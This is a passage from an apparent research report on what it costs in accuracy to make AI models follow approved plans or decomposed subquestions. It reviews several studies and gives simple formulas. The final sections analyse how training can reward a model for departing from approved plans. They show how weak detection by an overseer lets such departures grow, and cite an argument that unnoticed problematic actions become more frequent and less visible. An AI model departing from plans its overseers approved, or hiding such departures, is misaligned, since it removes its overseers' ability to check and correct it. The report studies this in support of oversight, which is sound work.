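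If a subquestion depends on an earlier answer, the model first writes the subquestion with a reference to that answer, then replaces the reference with the answer once it is available.

Suppose the user adds that they think the answer is no, which is wrong. With chain of thought or one-context decomposition, that remark is in the context while the model recalls each date. With factored decomposition, the calls that look up the dates don't include the remark, but the final call does.

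### Accuracy and faithfulness in 2023

Radhakrishnan and colleagues used 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four sets: HotpotQA (yes-or-no questions only), StrategyQA (questions with unstated intermediate steps), OpenBookQA (elementary science), and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The model they tested was built on the same base model as Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and wrote its own subquestions after seeing worked examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

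| Questions | No written reasoning | Chain of thought | One-context decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0 | 87.3 | 86.7 | 83.0 |
| StrategyQA | 79.0 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 83.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 88.0 | 91.0 | 90.3 | 85.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 74.7 | 78.7 | 77.3 | 75.3 |
| Average | 79.7 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |

One-context decomposition lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. Factored decomposition lowered it by 4.2 points, a retention of 0.95, and with 1,200 questions that drop is probably real. Nearly all of it came from putting the subquestions in separate contexts.

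The researchers were willing to lose some accuracy if the written reasoning became more faithful, meaning that it reflected how the model actually reached its answer. They could not observe this directly, so they tested it indirectly. In one test, they cut the reasoning short and checked how soon the model settled on its final answer. In another, they inserted a mistake into one step, had the model continue from there and checked whether the answer changed. They also tried to bias the model, either by having the user suggest a wrong answer or by making "A" the correct choice in every worked example.

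| Test | Chain of thought | One-context decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to shortened reasoning (higher means more reliance on it) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion (points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |
| Accuracy lost when every example's answer is "A" (points) | 1.2 | 2.8 | −2.1 |

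Factored decomposition did best on the first three tests, and the differences on the fourth were small. A wrong suggestion swayed answers most under one-context decomposition, so writing subquestions does not by itself protect against bias, though keeping the suggestion away from the subquestions helps.

The inserted-mistake test is harder to interpret because a model that notices the mistake, corrects it and keeps its answer is scored as unfaithful. Some of the extra faithfulness may therefore be the same effect as the lost accuracy, because a wrong subanswer is more likely to make the final answer wrong when the final answer depends more on the subanswers.

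### Models trained to reason

Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not know whether further training would remove this trade-off. No published study appears to have repeated their full comparison, measuring both accuracy and faithfulness, on models trained to reason at length.

*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how following an approved plan affects accuracy. The researchers gave nine models 1,433 multi-step factual questions and no search tool. They checked every list of subquestions by hand, so these lists are closer to approved plans than the ones in the 2023 study. The model answered the question directly, answered all the subquestions in one call, or answered each subquestion in a separate call without seeing the original question. The table gives percentage accuracy for five of the models, as a simple average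 over the six question sets.

| Model | Direct answer | Subquestions in one call | Subquestions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.9 | 31.7 | 35.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 32.1 | 43.1 | 44.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.9 | 62.0 | 61.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 71.0 | 67.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.6 | 72.9 | 69.0 |

Moving from one call to separate calls lowered accuracy by 3.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 3.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, similar to the equivalent loss of 3.8 points in 2023. The similarity is partly luck, since the questions and methods differ, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about 3 points whether or not the calls were separate. With separate calls, GPT-5.1 lost as much as 7.8 points on MuSiQue, the hardest question set, but gained 2.4 points on another.

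The gains for Llama and Qwen do not show that a fixed division beats free reasoning. Both models gave their direct answers without written steps, so some of the gain may come from working through the question at all. GPT-5.1 could reason before answering directly, so its baseline is closer to a free executor.

Factored decomposition has less to add if models trained to reason already rely on what they write, but evidence of this faithfulness is mixed. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that OpenAI's o4-mini needed 74 to 88% of its reasoning steps to reach its answer on five of six tasks, while most general-purpose models needed few of theirs. But *RFEval* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on checkable answers consistently made reasoning less faithful in the two model families it examined. Training for correctness and faithfulness at once is also difficult. In *Balancing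 Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), rewarding both equally often lowered accuracy and one of the measures of faithfulness.

Training can make a model better at using subquestions, though not necessarily at answering every one. In *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small Qwen model split competition math problems into at least three subproblems, then solve them and the original problem in one response. Before training, the model scored 40.2% with this method and 42.7% with chain of thought. After extended training on hard problems, it scored 51.3%, compared with 49.9% for a model trained to use chain of thought. The paper's headline gain of 8.6 points comes from a different training run, in which the chain-of-thought score fell from 42.7% to 37.5%.

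The model that scored 51.3% explicitly worked through every subproblem in 43% of its responses, down from 72% before training. When Liang and colleagues rewarded correct answers only if the response covered every subproblem, that share rose to 92%, but accuracy was 45.2%. Compared with the trained chain-of-thought model, dividing the problem raised accuracy by 1.4 points when the model could skip subproblems without losing the reward, and lowered it by 4.7 points when it could not.

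### People working on separate pieces

Researchers have also tried dividing problems among people. *Factored Cognition*, from the nonprofit research organisation Ought, examines whether many small contributions can solve a hard problem when the contributors do not know the whole problem. Ought hoped that models could learn to imitate these contributions and then combine them.

In late 2018, Ought (2018) ran seven one-hour sessions with 7 to 10 participants each. Most sessions used reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam. Participants saw one small part of a problem at a time, usually for 90 seconds, and could answer it or divide it further. Ought estimated that the groups needed at least one to two hours for questions that one person could answer in 5 to 10 minutes. They finished only a few, but Ought thought they could solve many or all of them with more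 time. It also suspected that the 90-second limit made the task needlessly hard.

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes a second experiment, with longer turns. In it, 103 programmers took ten-minute turns on math puzzles that one of them might solve alone in 20 to 90 minutes. Each programmer inherited the notes and code of those who came before. They solved 4 of 40 puzzles in 48 hours of work.

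That low success rate may not be due entirely to dividing the work, since the average puzzle received only 72 minutes in total and some players might have failed alone too. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in relay. But the handovers did cause visible problems. On one puzzle, a one-line bug survived to the end of a chain of 41 players, none of whom had long to look for it. One participant recalled sometimes spending all ten minutes reading, and made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

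Ought then moved from dividing tasks to dividing the job of checking answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that tasks of any interesting complexity had required extremely large trees of subtasks. Checking could require large trees too. One check grew to 42 subquestions and was still unfinished after two months.

The clearest accuracy figures come from Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An expert read a film review, made a true or false claim about it, and supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations. Another expert picked quotations that counted against the claim. Each judge saw one step of the argument, and the group accepted the claim only if every step passed. On 49 claims, the group was right 55% of the time when judges saw only the claim, 65% when they also saw quotations, and 69% when the smaller claims were added. Ought chose the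 passing thresholds after seeing the data, and other thresholds gave 55 to 67% for the full arguments. Ought did not test judges who had read the whole review, so the experiment did not measure an adherence cost.

### How accuracy is lost

Dividing a question can remove information needed to answer a subquestion. In Ought's film experiment, one false claim was that a movie featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which made the claim look plausible. The rest of the review made clear that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but those clues were too scattered to fit into a 200-character quotation. Radhakrishnan and colleagues saw a similar problem when their model wrote subquestions that made no sense on their own. The model sometimes repeated them unchanged and still got no answer.

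Errors also compound across subanswers, as they do across the steps of a long task. If one wrong subanswer ruins the result, dividing a question into k independent parts beats a free executor with success rate F only if the chance of getting each part right is above F^(1/k). With three subquestions and a free success rate of 80%, each part needs a success rate above about 93%. The requirement is lower when some mistakes don't change the final answer. For example, an executor that wrongly dates The Shins to 1998 still correctly concludes that they came before Paramore.

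Dividing a question can also leave out the part that matters most. Another claim in Ought's experiment was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread despite a ban in China. The smaller claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and none of the smaller claims addressed the reason for the excitement. Judges overlooked missing evidence of this kind in eight of the nine false claims they accepted.

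*One More Question is Enough* (2025) suggests that people cannot always identify the reasoning steps that help a model most. On specialised quantitative questions, a model trained to write subquestions produced better ones than models guided by five handwritten examples.

Dividing a question into subquestions can lose a right answer even when the division is complete and correct. Madhwal and colleagues describe a model that answered a question correctly but got the intermediate facts wrong when it had to state them. They suspect that it reached the direct answer by a shortcut. Exposing this may be useful to an overseer who wants to check the reasoning, but the model's score still falls.

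### How accuracy is gained

Some models know the facts they need but fail to combine them. In one of Madhwal and colleagues' examples, a model gave the wrong date when answering directly but the right one when subquestions led it through the intermediate step. Subquestions can also help as optional hints. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that adding them to the prompt improved both pass@1 and pass@k. But when the model trained with the hints on every problem, it came to depend on them and stopped improving.

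Separate calls also help by removing distractions. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five reasoning models olympiad math problems, either alone or with unrelated material. Accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points when two unrelated problems shared a prompt, and by 2.5 to 10 points when a long passage of Shakespeare came before a problem.

The models identified the Shakespeare text as irrelevant, but still reasoned less and double-checked less. Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning from Qwen3-32B, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model regenerate them. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time with no added text, and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text in front.

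These problems were unrelated, so separating them removed only distractions. The parts of a single question usually share some context, and splitting them into separate calls removes that too. A planner could pass each call just the context it needs, but it would have to identify that context in advance.

An overseer can also use subquestions as a check without making the executor follow them. Madhwal and colleagues had models answer both directly and through subquestions, and withheld the direct answer when the two disagreed. With GPT-5.1 on HotpotQA, this check distinguished right from wrong answers better than asking the model whether it was sure (a score of 0.79 against 0.67, where 0.5 is chance). On CRAG, another question set, asking the model whether it was sure worked better, because the model often gave the same wrong answer both ways. The check used more than five times as many tokens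 as a direct answer and withheld some correct answers, but it did not change the answers that remained.

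## Whether the cost grows with capability

In the study by Madhwal and colleagues, answering subquestions in separate calls helped two weak models and hurt three stronger ones. If approved plans follow the same pattern, a plan that helps one model could hurt its successor, and requiring approved plans would reduce performance more with each new release.

### A simple model of the cost

The following model is an illustration and does not come from data. A task has k steps, and the executor carries out each one correctly with probability r. Left alone, the executor chooses a wrong approach with probability e. The imposed plan is wrong for the task with probability m. A wrong approach always fails, so

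F = rᵏ(1 − e)

P = rᵏ(1 − m)

adherence cost = F − P = rᵏ(m − e)

The plan helps if it is wrong less often than the executor's own choice would be. The table compares two executors following the same plan, with k = 10 and m = 0.2.

| Executor | r | e | Free success | Success under the plan | Adherence cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.95 | 0.40 | 35.9% | 47.9% | −12.0 points |
| Strong | 0.99 | 0.05 | 85.9% | 72.4% | 13.6 points |

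The weak executor gains 12 points, and the strong one loses almost 14. The most an executor can lose is m, or 20 points. A perfect executor, with r = 1 and e = 0, would lose that much because it would fail only when the plan was wrong.

The cost also does not have to grow if the planner improves along with the executor. If the plan were wrong only 5% of the time, the strong executor would lose nothing by following it, and if it were wrong 2% of the time, the executor would gain almost 3 points. If the same model plans and executes, every upgrade improves both, though the planner may still lack information that the executor sees later. A person who writes plans, or who rejects unfamiliar ones, may not improve at the same pace.

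Retention in this model is (1 − m)/(1 − e), which does not depend on r, the executor's reliability at each step. If e is 0.1 and m is 0.2, retention is 0.89. Raising r from 0.95 to 0.99 leaves retention unchanged but increases the cost from 6 points to 9, only because the executor finishes more of what it starts.

### Three models on four suites

The free and fixed-plan scores from Oota and colleagues form twelve pairs, one for each combination of model and suite. The table converts each pair to an adherence cost in percentage points, which is negative where the plan helped. The last column gives the average for hierarchical plans.

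| Model | Average free success (%) | ALFWorld | Mind2Web | SWE-bench | WebArena | Average, fixed | Average, hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 33.4 | −11.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 8.3 | −0.3 | −13.1 |
| Qwen3.6 | 27.2 | −1.5 | 0.6 | −12.4 | −3.2 | −4.1 | −9.5 |
| Gemma-4 | 15.2 | −40.3 | −9.6 | −12.0 | 2.8 | −14.8 | −18.6 |

On average, the better a model did on its own, the less it gained from a fixed plan. Gemma's very large gain on ALFWorld exaggerates the trend, but the models stay in the same order without that suite.

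Part of any apparent rise in cost with capability comes from the calculation, because the success rate without a plan is used to measure both. Suppose two models each solve 50% of tasks on average, with or without a plan. By luck, one scores 54% without a plan and the other 46%. The first then looks more capable and seems to lose 4 points when following a plan, while the second looks less capable and seems to gain 4.

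*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring a model's capability on different tasks from those used to measure its gain. The same method can be applied to the twelve pairs. If the models are ranked for each suite by their free scores on the other three suites, DeepSeek always comes first and Gemma last, and DeepSeek still has the highest performance cost on three of the four suites. Luck in the free runs therefore does not explain the whole pattern. But with only three models, one model's peculiarity, such as Gemma's trouble with a single long loop, can produce a trend.

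The gain from hierarchical plans does not decline steadily as models get stronger. DeepSeek, the strongest model on average, gained more from them than Qwen did. Each model wrote its own plans in this study, so a better executor also had a better planner.

The computer-use results from Zingrillo and colleagues also count against the idea that the performance loss simply grows with capability. Sonnet 5 had a higher free success rate than Kimi K2.5 but lost less by following a plan written without seeing the screen. In the simple model, retention is never lower than 1 − m, so Sonnet's retention of 0.76 would mean that at least 24% of its plans were wrong, and Kimi's retention of 0.61 that at least 39% were. Better planning could explain why Sonnet lost less, but the two models come from different companies and differ in many other ways.

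### When teams of agents stop paying

The largest study of how structure interacts with capability concerns teams of agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models and six benchmarks. That produced 260 combinations, since one model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks. The teams were:

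- Independent: several agents attempt the same task separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- Decentralized: the agents debate over several rounds.
- Centralized: an orchestrator divides the task, hands the parts to workers and combines the results.
- Hybrid: a centralized team whose workers can also exchange some messages directly.

The table gives average success in percent, ordered by how well single agents did.

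| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralized team | Best of the four teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | 31.9 | 34.7 (decentralized) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 (independent) |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9 | 63.1 | 63.1 (centralized) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52.2 | 50.6 | 51.1 (hybrid) |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8 | 28.2 | 34.6 (hybrid) |
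| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9 | 62.1 | 66.4 (decentralized) |

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The best team beat the single agent on the three benchmarks below that level and lost on two of the three above it, the exception being WorkBench.

The size of the gain depended much more on the task. Single agents did about equally well on Terminal-Bench and Finance Agent, but the best team gained less than a point on Terminal-Bench and 28 points on Finance Agent. Financial questions were easy to divide among workers. One could research news and regulation, another company filings and a third operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings.

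Crafting does not split this way. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite into the crafting grid and crafted it. A centralized team assigned the recipe lookup to one worker, the inventory check to a second and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe was instantaneous and every worker could already see the inventory, so only the third worker was needed.

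### How far a team resembles a plan

In a centralized team, as with an executor following an approved plan, someone other than the worker decides how to divide the task. A bad division wastes effort or separates steps that belong together. PlanCraft clearly shows this kind of loss.

Orchestrated teams otherwise differ from a single executor following an approved plan. The orchestrator can change how the task is divided between rounds, and nobody approves the division. Each worker sees only part of the history, so some of the loss comes from messages that omit information, as in factored decomposition. A single executor keeps its whole history and has nobody to coordinate with. Independent teams don't divide the task, so we can't learn anything about plans from their results.

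The teams may also have done more work than the single agents. Kim and colleagues describe the computing budgets as matched, but according to their appendix, a single agent could use at most 10 iterations, while a centralized team's three workers could each use three per round for up to five rounds, or 45 in total. In practice, single agents averaged 7.2 turns and centralized teams averaged 27.7, with about three times as many tokens per success. Some of the teams' gain on Finance Agent may therefore come from extra work, but they did worse on PlanCraft even with that extra work.

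### Where the 45% comes from

The threshold comes from a regression, an equation that predicts the success rate from 19 features of the model, task and team. Let a be the number of agents on a logarithmic scale and z the single agent's success, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. Two of the terms are

0.040a − 0.236za

At average single-agent success, z is 0 and more agents raise the predicted score slightly. As z rises, the second term grows, and the two cancel at

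z = 0.040 / 0.236 ≈ 0.17

Kim and colleagues convert this to a success rate of about 45%. But they report an average single-agent success rate of 46.6%, so a point 0.17 standard deviations above average should be somewhat higher than 46.6%. The calculation also leaves out other terms that change when a team grows, such as its efficiency.

The uncertainty matters more than the exact conversion. The 95% interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155. If the other coefficient is unchanged, the crossing is 0.31 standard deviations below average at the low end of that interval and 0.66 above average at the high end.

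The second coefficient is also less certain than its p-value of 0.004 suggests. That value assumes all 260 combinations are independent, but 40 or more of them come from each benchmark, so a peculiarity of one benchmark affects many results at once. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the p-value rose to 0.105.

They nevertheless call the saturation effect their most robust finding, because the coefficient for single-agent success stayed significant. But that coefficient is positive, which means that teams also do well on tasks that single agents find easy. It does not show that adding agents stops helping. Another result that held up comes closer to supporting that claim. Teams more prone to compounding errors did worse, relative to other teams, where single-agent success was high.

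The rule concerns how often a model succeeds at a particular task, not how capable it is in general. Kim and colleagues rated models with an index of general capability and found no significant evidence that the effects of efficiency or message density on success varied with that index.

Three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, all scored 75 on the capability index, above every model used to fit the equation. On BrowseComp-Plus, their single-agent success rates were 45%, 36% and 34%, and the best team added 3, 14 and 14 points. Consistent with the rule, the model that did best alone gained least, despite their equal index scores. The equation wrongly predicted that a hybrid team would be best for all three and solve 56% of tasks. Hybrid teams solved 39 to 44% and were never best.

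If this distinction holds for plans, a plan that once helped a model with a task could lower its performance after an upgrade makes that task easy. The upgraded model might still benefit from plans on harder tasks.

### Challenges to the 45% rule

Kim and colleagues report that in 15 of 16 pairings of a model with SWE-bench or Terminal-Bench, the threshold correctly predicted whether the best team would gain. However, each pairing had only 20 tasks, so its success rate was uncertain by about 20 points either way.

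Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reexamined these results in an audit of nine studies. On the two benchmarks, centralized teams scored an average of 4.2 points below single agents. The loss was larger on Terminal-Bench, at 6.7 points, although single agents there averaged well under 45%. On SWE-bench, GPT-5-nano rose from 5% alone to 35% in a team, while the other models lost about 6 points on average. That fits the idea that weak models gain most, but GPT-5-nano's gain was only six tasks.

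The audit's broader objection is that studies often compare a team, which makes many calls to a model, with one answer from a single agent. Across five of the studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model also answered several times and a fixed rule, such as a majority vote, picked the result. Search plans also lost their advantage on SWE-bench when Oota and colleagues gave the free executor extra runs.

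*PACE* also gives a mathematical reason to expect a threshold, though not at any particular level. Suppose each agent is right with probability p. In a round of discussion, an agent that is wrong becomes right with probability g, and one that is right becomes wrong with probability h. The change in accuracy is

(1 − p)g − ph

This is negative when p is above g/(g + h). If discussion corrects 30% of wrong answers (g) and spoils 10% of right ones (h), the threshold is 75%. If the two rates are reversed, it is 25%. A threshold of 45% requires h to be about 1.2 times g, and nothing suggests that this ratio holds across tasks. A reliable outside check, such as a test suite that rejects bad changes, lowers h and moves the threshold toward 100%.

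The same arithmetic applies to plans. In the invented set of 100 tasks used earlier to define adherence cost, the plan rescued 7 of the free executor's 50 failures and spoiled 15 of its 50 successes, so g is 0.14 and h is 0.30. If those rates stayed the same, the plan would lower the success rate of any executor that succeeds on more than 32% of tasks without it, because a stronger executor has more successes to spoil and fewer failures to rescue. The rates would probably change, though, since a stronger executor may notice a bad step and work around it if the program allows that.

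### A test with simulated customers

In Kim and colleagues' benchmarks, no user takes part in the task. Yang and Shi tested the rule on τ²-bench, where an agent helps a simulated customer with an airline, retail or telecom problem while following a written policy. They ran about 7,950 conversations with six models, comparing a single agent with a team of three. In the team, an orchestrator planned and spoke to the customer, a second agent used the database, and a third gave advice on the policy. They limited how many tokens the team could write, based on how many the single agent had used.

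The team did much worse than the single agent, scoring an average of 28 points lower (95% interval 12 to 44) in the main analysis, which covered 12 combinations of model and problem type. In two combinations, the single agent was weak enough for the 45% rule to predict a gain, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. When the token limit was removed for these two, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times the single agent's typical number of tokens.

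These results are evidence against 45% as a general threshold, but they do not show whether the loss grows with capability. The team's result relative to the single agent's was an estimated 0.41 points lower for each additional point of capability, as measured on the other types of problem. The 95% interval runs from −1.51 to 0.68 points, so the data are compatible with a steep decline, no relationship or a moderate rise.

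The team also had a flaw that probably made it look worse. Its orchestrator planned without seeing the descriptions of the database tools. Of the orchestrator's orders to change a record, the database agent carried out only about a quarter exactly as written. Yang and Shi had built a fix but did not rerun the full experiment with it. Some of the 28-point loss may therefore come from planning without knowing what the tools could do, which a better-informed planner would avoid.

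The results also depended on the choice of simulated customer. In one combination, where the single agent succeeded close to 45% of the time, the team tied with the single agent under one simulated customer and beat it by 10 points under another. An effect that changes this much with the simulated customer is hard to attribute to the model's capability.

### Help that a stronger model needs less

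A strong model can write a program that guides a weaker one through a whole class of tasks, instead of supplying a plan for each task. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, tested this on 3,900 questions about what people in a story or scene believe or want. The strong models saw 5% of the questions with answers and could revise their programs any number of times before submitting them for testing on the full set.

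The best program raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 49% to 91% but helped the stronger Gemini-3.5-flash less. Two target models are thin evidence for a trend, and a model that starts with higher accuracy has less room to improve. The simple model predicts that a plan should eventually hurt a strong enough executor. The comparison does not show this, because both models improved.

The programs also did work that an approved plan usually leaves to the executor. They sorted the questions by type, enforced the answer format and worked out some answers in ordinary code. On one of the four question sets, fixed rules could determine the answers, so the gain there came largely from taking the reasoning away from the model.

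The study provides better evidence about the planner. When the model that wrote the program used more reasoning effort, the program worked better, at every level tested. In the simple model, a better planner lowers m, which can offset an improvement in the executor.

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, reports a reversal he calls the "Prompting Inversion". He gave grade-school math problems to three OpenAI models. One prompt simply asked them to think step by step. The other told them to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, and no outside knowledge or common sense.

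| Model | Problems | Step by step (%) | With added rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 91 | 93 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 93 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 96.4 | 94.0 |

In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests will not come. She has invited 16 people, so she needs 12 bags. Without the added rules, GPT-4o allowed for the absent guests twice and answered nine. With the rules, it got the right answer. Khan argues that GPT-5 no longer needed this protection and instead began to read problems too literally.

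This is weak evidence about plans, because the prompt restricted what the model could assume and did not tell it which steps to take. The advantage on GPT-4o rests on four problems, and chance alone would make all four favor the same prompt one time in eight. The GPT-5 difference is larger, at 31 more errors under the added rules, but it comes from one set of easy problems on which both prompts score close to 100%. Khan ran each problem once per prompt. His label for GPT-5 is dated October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released a model under that name, so it is unclear which model he tested.

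### Longer tasks for stronger models

The simple model leaves out one of the main benefits of structure. It assumes that the executor carries out each step equally well with or without a plan, but a program that restates the current subgoal and clears away old mistakes may make steps more reliable. Let s be the reliability of each step under the plan. Then

adherence cost = rᵏ(1 − e) − sᵏ(1 − m)

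If the strong executor again has r = 0.99, e = 0.05 and m = 0.2, and the plan halves its per-step error rate, then s = 0.995.

| Steps in the task | Free success | Success under the plan | Adherence cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85.9% | 76.1% | 9.8 points |
| 50 | 57.5% | 62.3% | −4.8 points |
| 100 | 34.8% | 48.5% | −13.7 points |

The plan is still wrong far more often than the executor's own approach would be, but at 35 steps or more, the added reliability makes up for this. A strong executor can therefore do worse with a plan on short tasks but better with the same kind of plan on long ones.

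The results from Oota and colleagues fit this account. Structure helped mainly on longer tasks, and DeepSeek gained 40 points from hierarchical plans on ALFWorld even though it was the strongest of the three models on average. The Finance Agent tasks used by Kim and colleagues are also substantial, typically taking an expert 15 to 30 minutes, though dividing them among workers probably affected the results more than their length did.

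Better executors will have a later crossing point. If the executor made a tenth as many errors per step (r = 0.999) and the plan still halved them, the plan would start to help only at 344 steps. Whether following plans hurts stronger models' performance more in everyday use therefore depends partly on whether people give them the same tasks as before or much longer ones.

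## From performance cost to pressure on approved plans

A plan that lowers an executor's success rate gives developers a reason to stop using it. Training could also wear the plan away without anyone deciding to drop it. The argument has three steps:

1. On some tasks, the executor succeeds more often when it departs from the plan.
2. The reward in training depends on success, whether or not the executor followed the plan.
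3. Training makes rewarded behavior more common, so the executor departs more often.

The measurements so far cover the first step, and their results vary with the task, the model and the plan. The other two steps are about training.

### Where the argument comes from

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), the body of the essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, contains an early version of this argument. It contrasts process-based systems, which divide tasks in ways people can understand, with outcome-based systems, which learn end to end.

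The essay gives the example of a system that answers questions by searching the web. In the process-based version, one network writes search queries, a second picks relevant extracts and a third summarises them. Each learns its job from human demonstrations or feedback. A developer could then train the query-writing network on ratings of the final answers. The answers might improve, but nothing would keep the queries similar to ones a person would write. Ought argues that training a whole system on one overall metric can almost always improve that metric, but that the parts soon stop making sense on their own.

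Ought also worried about competition. Computer vision and language processing began with structured systems, and end-to-end systems replaced them because they did much better on standard benchmarks. Ought expected strong pressure to optimise most digital systems end to end, but less pressure if process-based systems performed well. In this report's terms, the pressure depends on the adherence cost.

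Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, describes how training could strengthen unwanted behavior. If an AI does something slightly problematic that helps it do its task, and nobody notices, training reinforces the action. Over time the AI does more of the same, more skilfully and less visibly. Byrnes is writing about power-seeking, but skipping an approved step could become more common in the same way.

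Byrnes examines a remedy proposed by Holden Karnofsky, which is to audit some of the AI's proposed steps before they happen and train only on the auditor's verdicts. Byrnes thinks this would stop the loop, but that its performance cost, perhaps zero or negative for the AIs of the time, would become very high for much more capable ones. For example, an AI designing an airplane might propose asking a bolt supplier about the temperature used to temper its steel. To pick that proposal out from thousands of similar ones, the auditor would need to understand much of the design. Byrnes gives no measurements to support this argument. He also assumes AIs that learn somewhat as brains do, and warns that his conclusions may not apply to language models.

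### The size of the push

Before training, the executor departs from the plan in a share p₀ of runs, and after training in a share p. A successful run earns a reward of 1 and a failed run earns 0, with a bonus b for following the plan. Many training methods also penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the one it started as. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

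Suppose training can change only how often the executor departs, and that it succeeds at rate F when it departs and P when it follows the plan. Training then maximises

pF + (1 − p)(P + b) − β[p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × exp((F − P − b)/β)

So training multiplies the odds of departing from the plan by exp((adherence cost − bonus)/β). For example, Claude Sonnet 5 lost 12.2 points on desktop tasks when it followed plans written without seeing the screen. If the adherence cost is therefore 0.122, the bonus is zero and β = 0.05, the odds grow by a factor of about 11.5. An executor that departed in 5% of runs before training would depart in about 38% afterwards.

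The table shows how often the executor departs from the approved plan after training, starting from a rate of 5%. The last row uses the cost of DeepSeek's fixed plans on ALFWorld, where the plans helped.

| Adherence cost | β = 0.2 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.2 points | 8.8% | 37.7% | 99.99% |
| 2 points | 5.5% | 7.3% | 28.0% |
| −11.6 points | 2.9% | 0.5% | under 0.001% |

Training would settle at these rates if it ran to completion, but real training usually stops earlier. The penalty can also be weaker than the formula suggests. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI set the penalty's coefficient to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 training steps. The coefficient is not directly comparable with β here, because the training method rescales the rewards. But replacing the reference model lets the odds of a departure start growing again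 from their new level. In the example with β = 0.05, a second complete round would raise departures from 38% to 87%.

An overseer can push back by penalising departures. If the overseer detects a departure with probability q, a penalty of k costs the executor qk on average, so the penalty needed to break even is

k = adherence cost / q

For a cost of 12.2 points, that is 0.244 if the overseer catches half of all departures. If the overseer catches one in ten, it is 1.22, which is more than the reward for solving the task.

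A break-even penalty only keeps departures at 5%. Reducing them to 1% with β = 0.05 requires an average penalty of about 0.205, or 2.05 per detected departure if the overseer catches one in ten. False alarms also raise the break-even penalty. If the overseer wrongly flags a share f of the runs that followed the plan, it becomes the performance cost divided by q − f. With q = 0.5 and f = 0.2, it rises from 0.244 to 0.407. Some false alarms are likely with detailed plans, since the two people who judged whole runs for Oota and colleagues often disagreed about whether the executor had followed its plan.

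### Assumptions behind the formula

Training can reinforce departures only if the executor sometimes makes them. DeepSeek-AI's method samples a group of 16 outputs for each question and compares their rewards. If 5% of runs depart from the plan, 56% of groups contain at least one departure, but that share falls to 1.6% if only 0.1% of runs depart.

Two studies of other skills show how much this matters. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trained small models on puzzle games and found that a count from the untrained model could predict whether it would start to learn. In *Plan Before Search* (2026), direct reinforcement learning failed to teach planning to one small model whose outputs varied too little at the start. An executor that almost never leaves its plan may be similarly slow to learn when leaving would help. Strict enforcement makes some departures impossible.

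The departure also has to get credit for the success. DeepSeek-AI's method scores each run by subtracting the group's average reward from the run's own and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one run in a group of 16 departs from the plan and succeeds while the others follow it and fail, the departing run scores about 3.9 and each of the others about −0.26. Training then makes everything in the successful run more likely, including any steps that didn't help. If all 16 runs succeed or all 16 fail, the comparison favors neither departing nor following.

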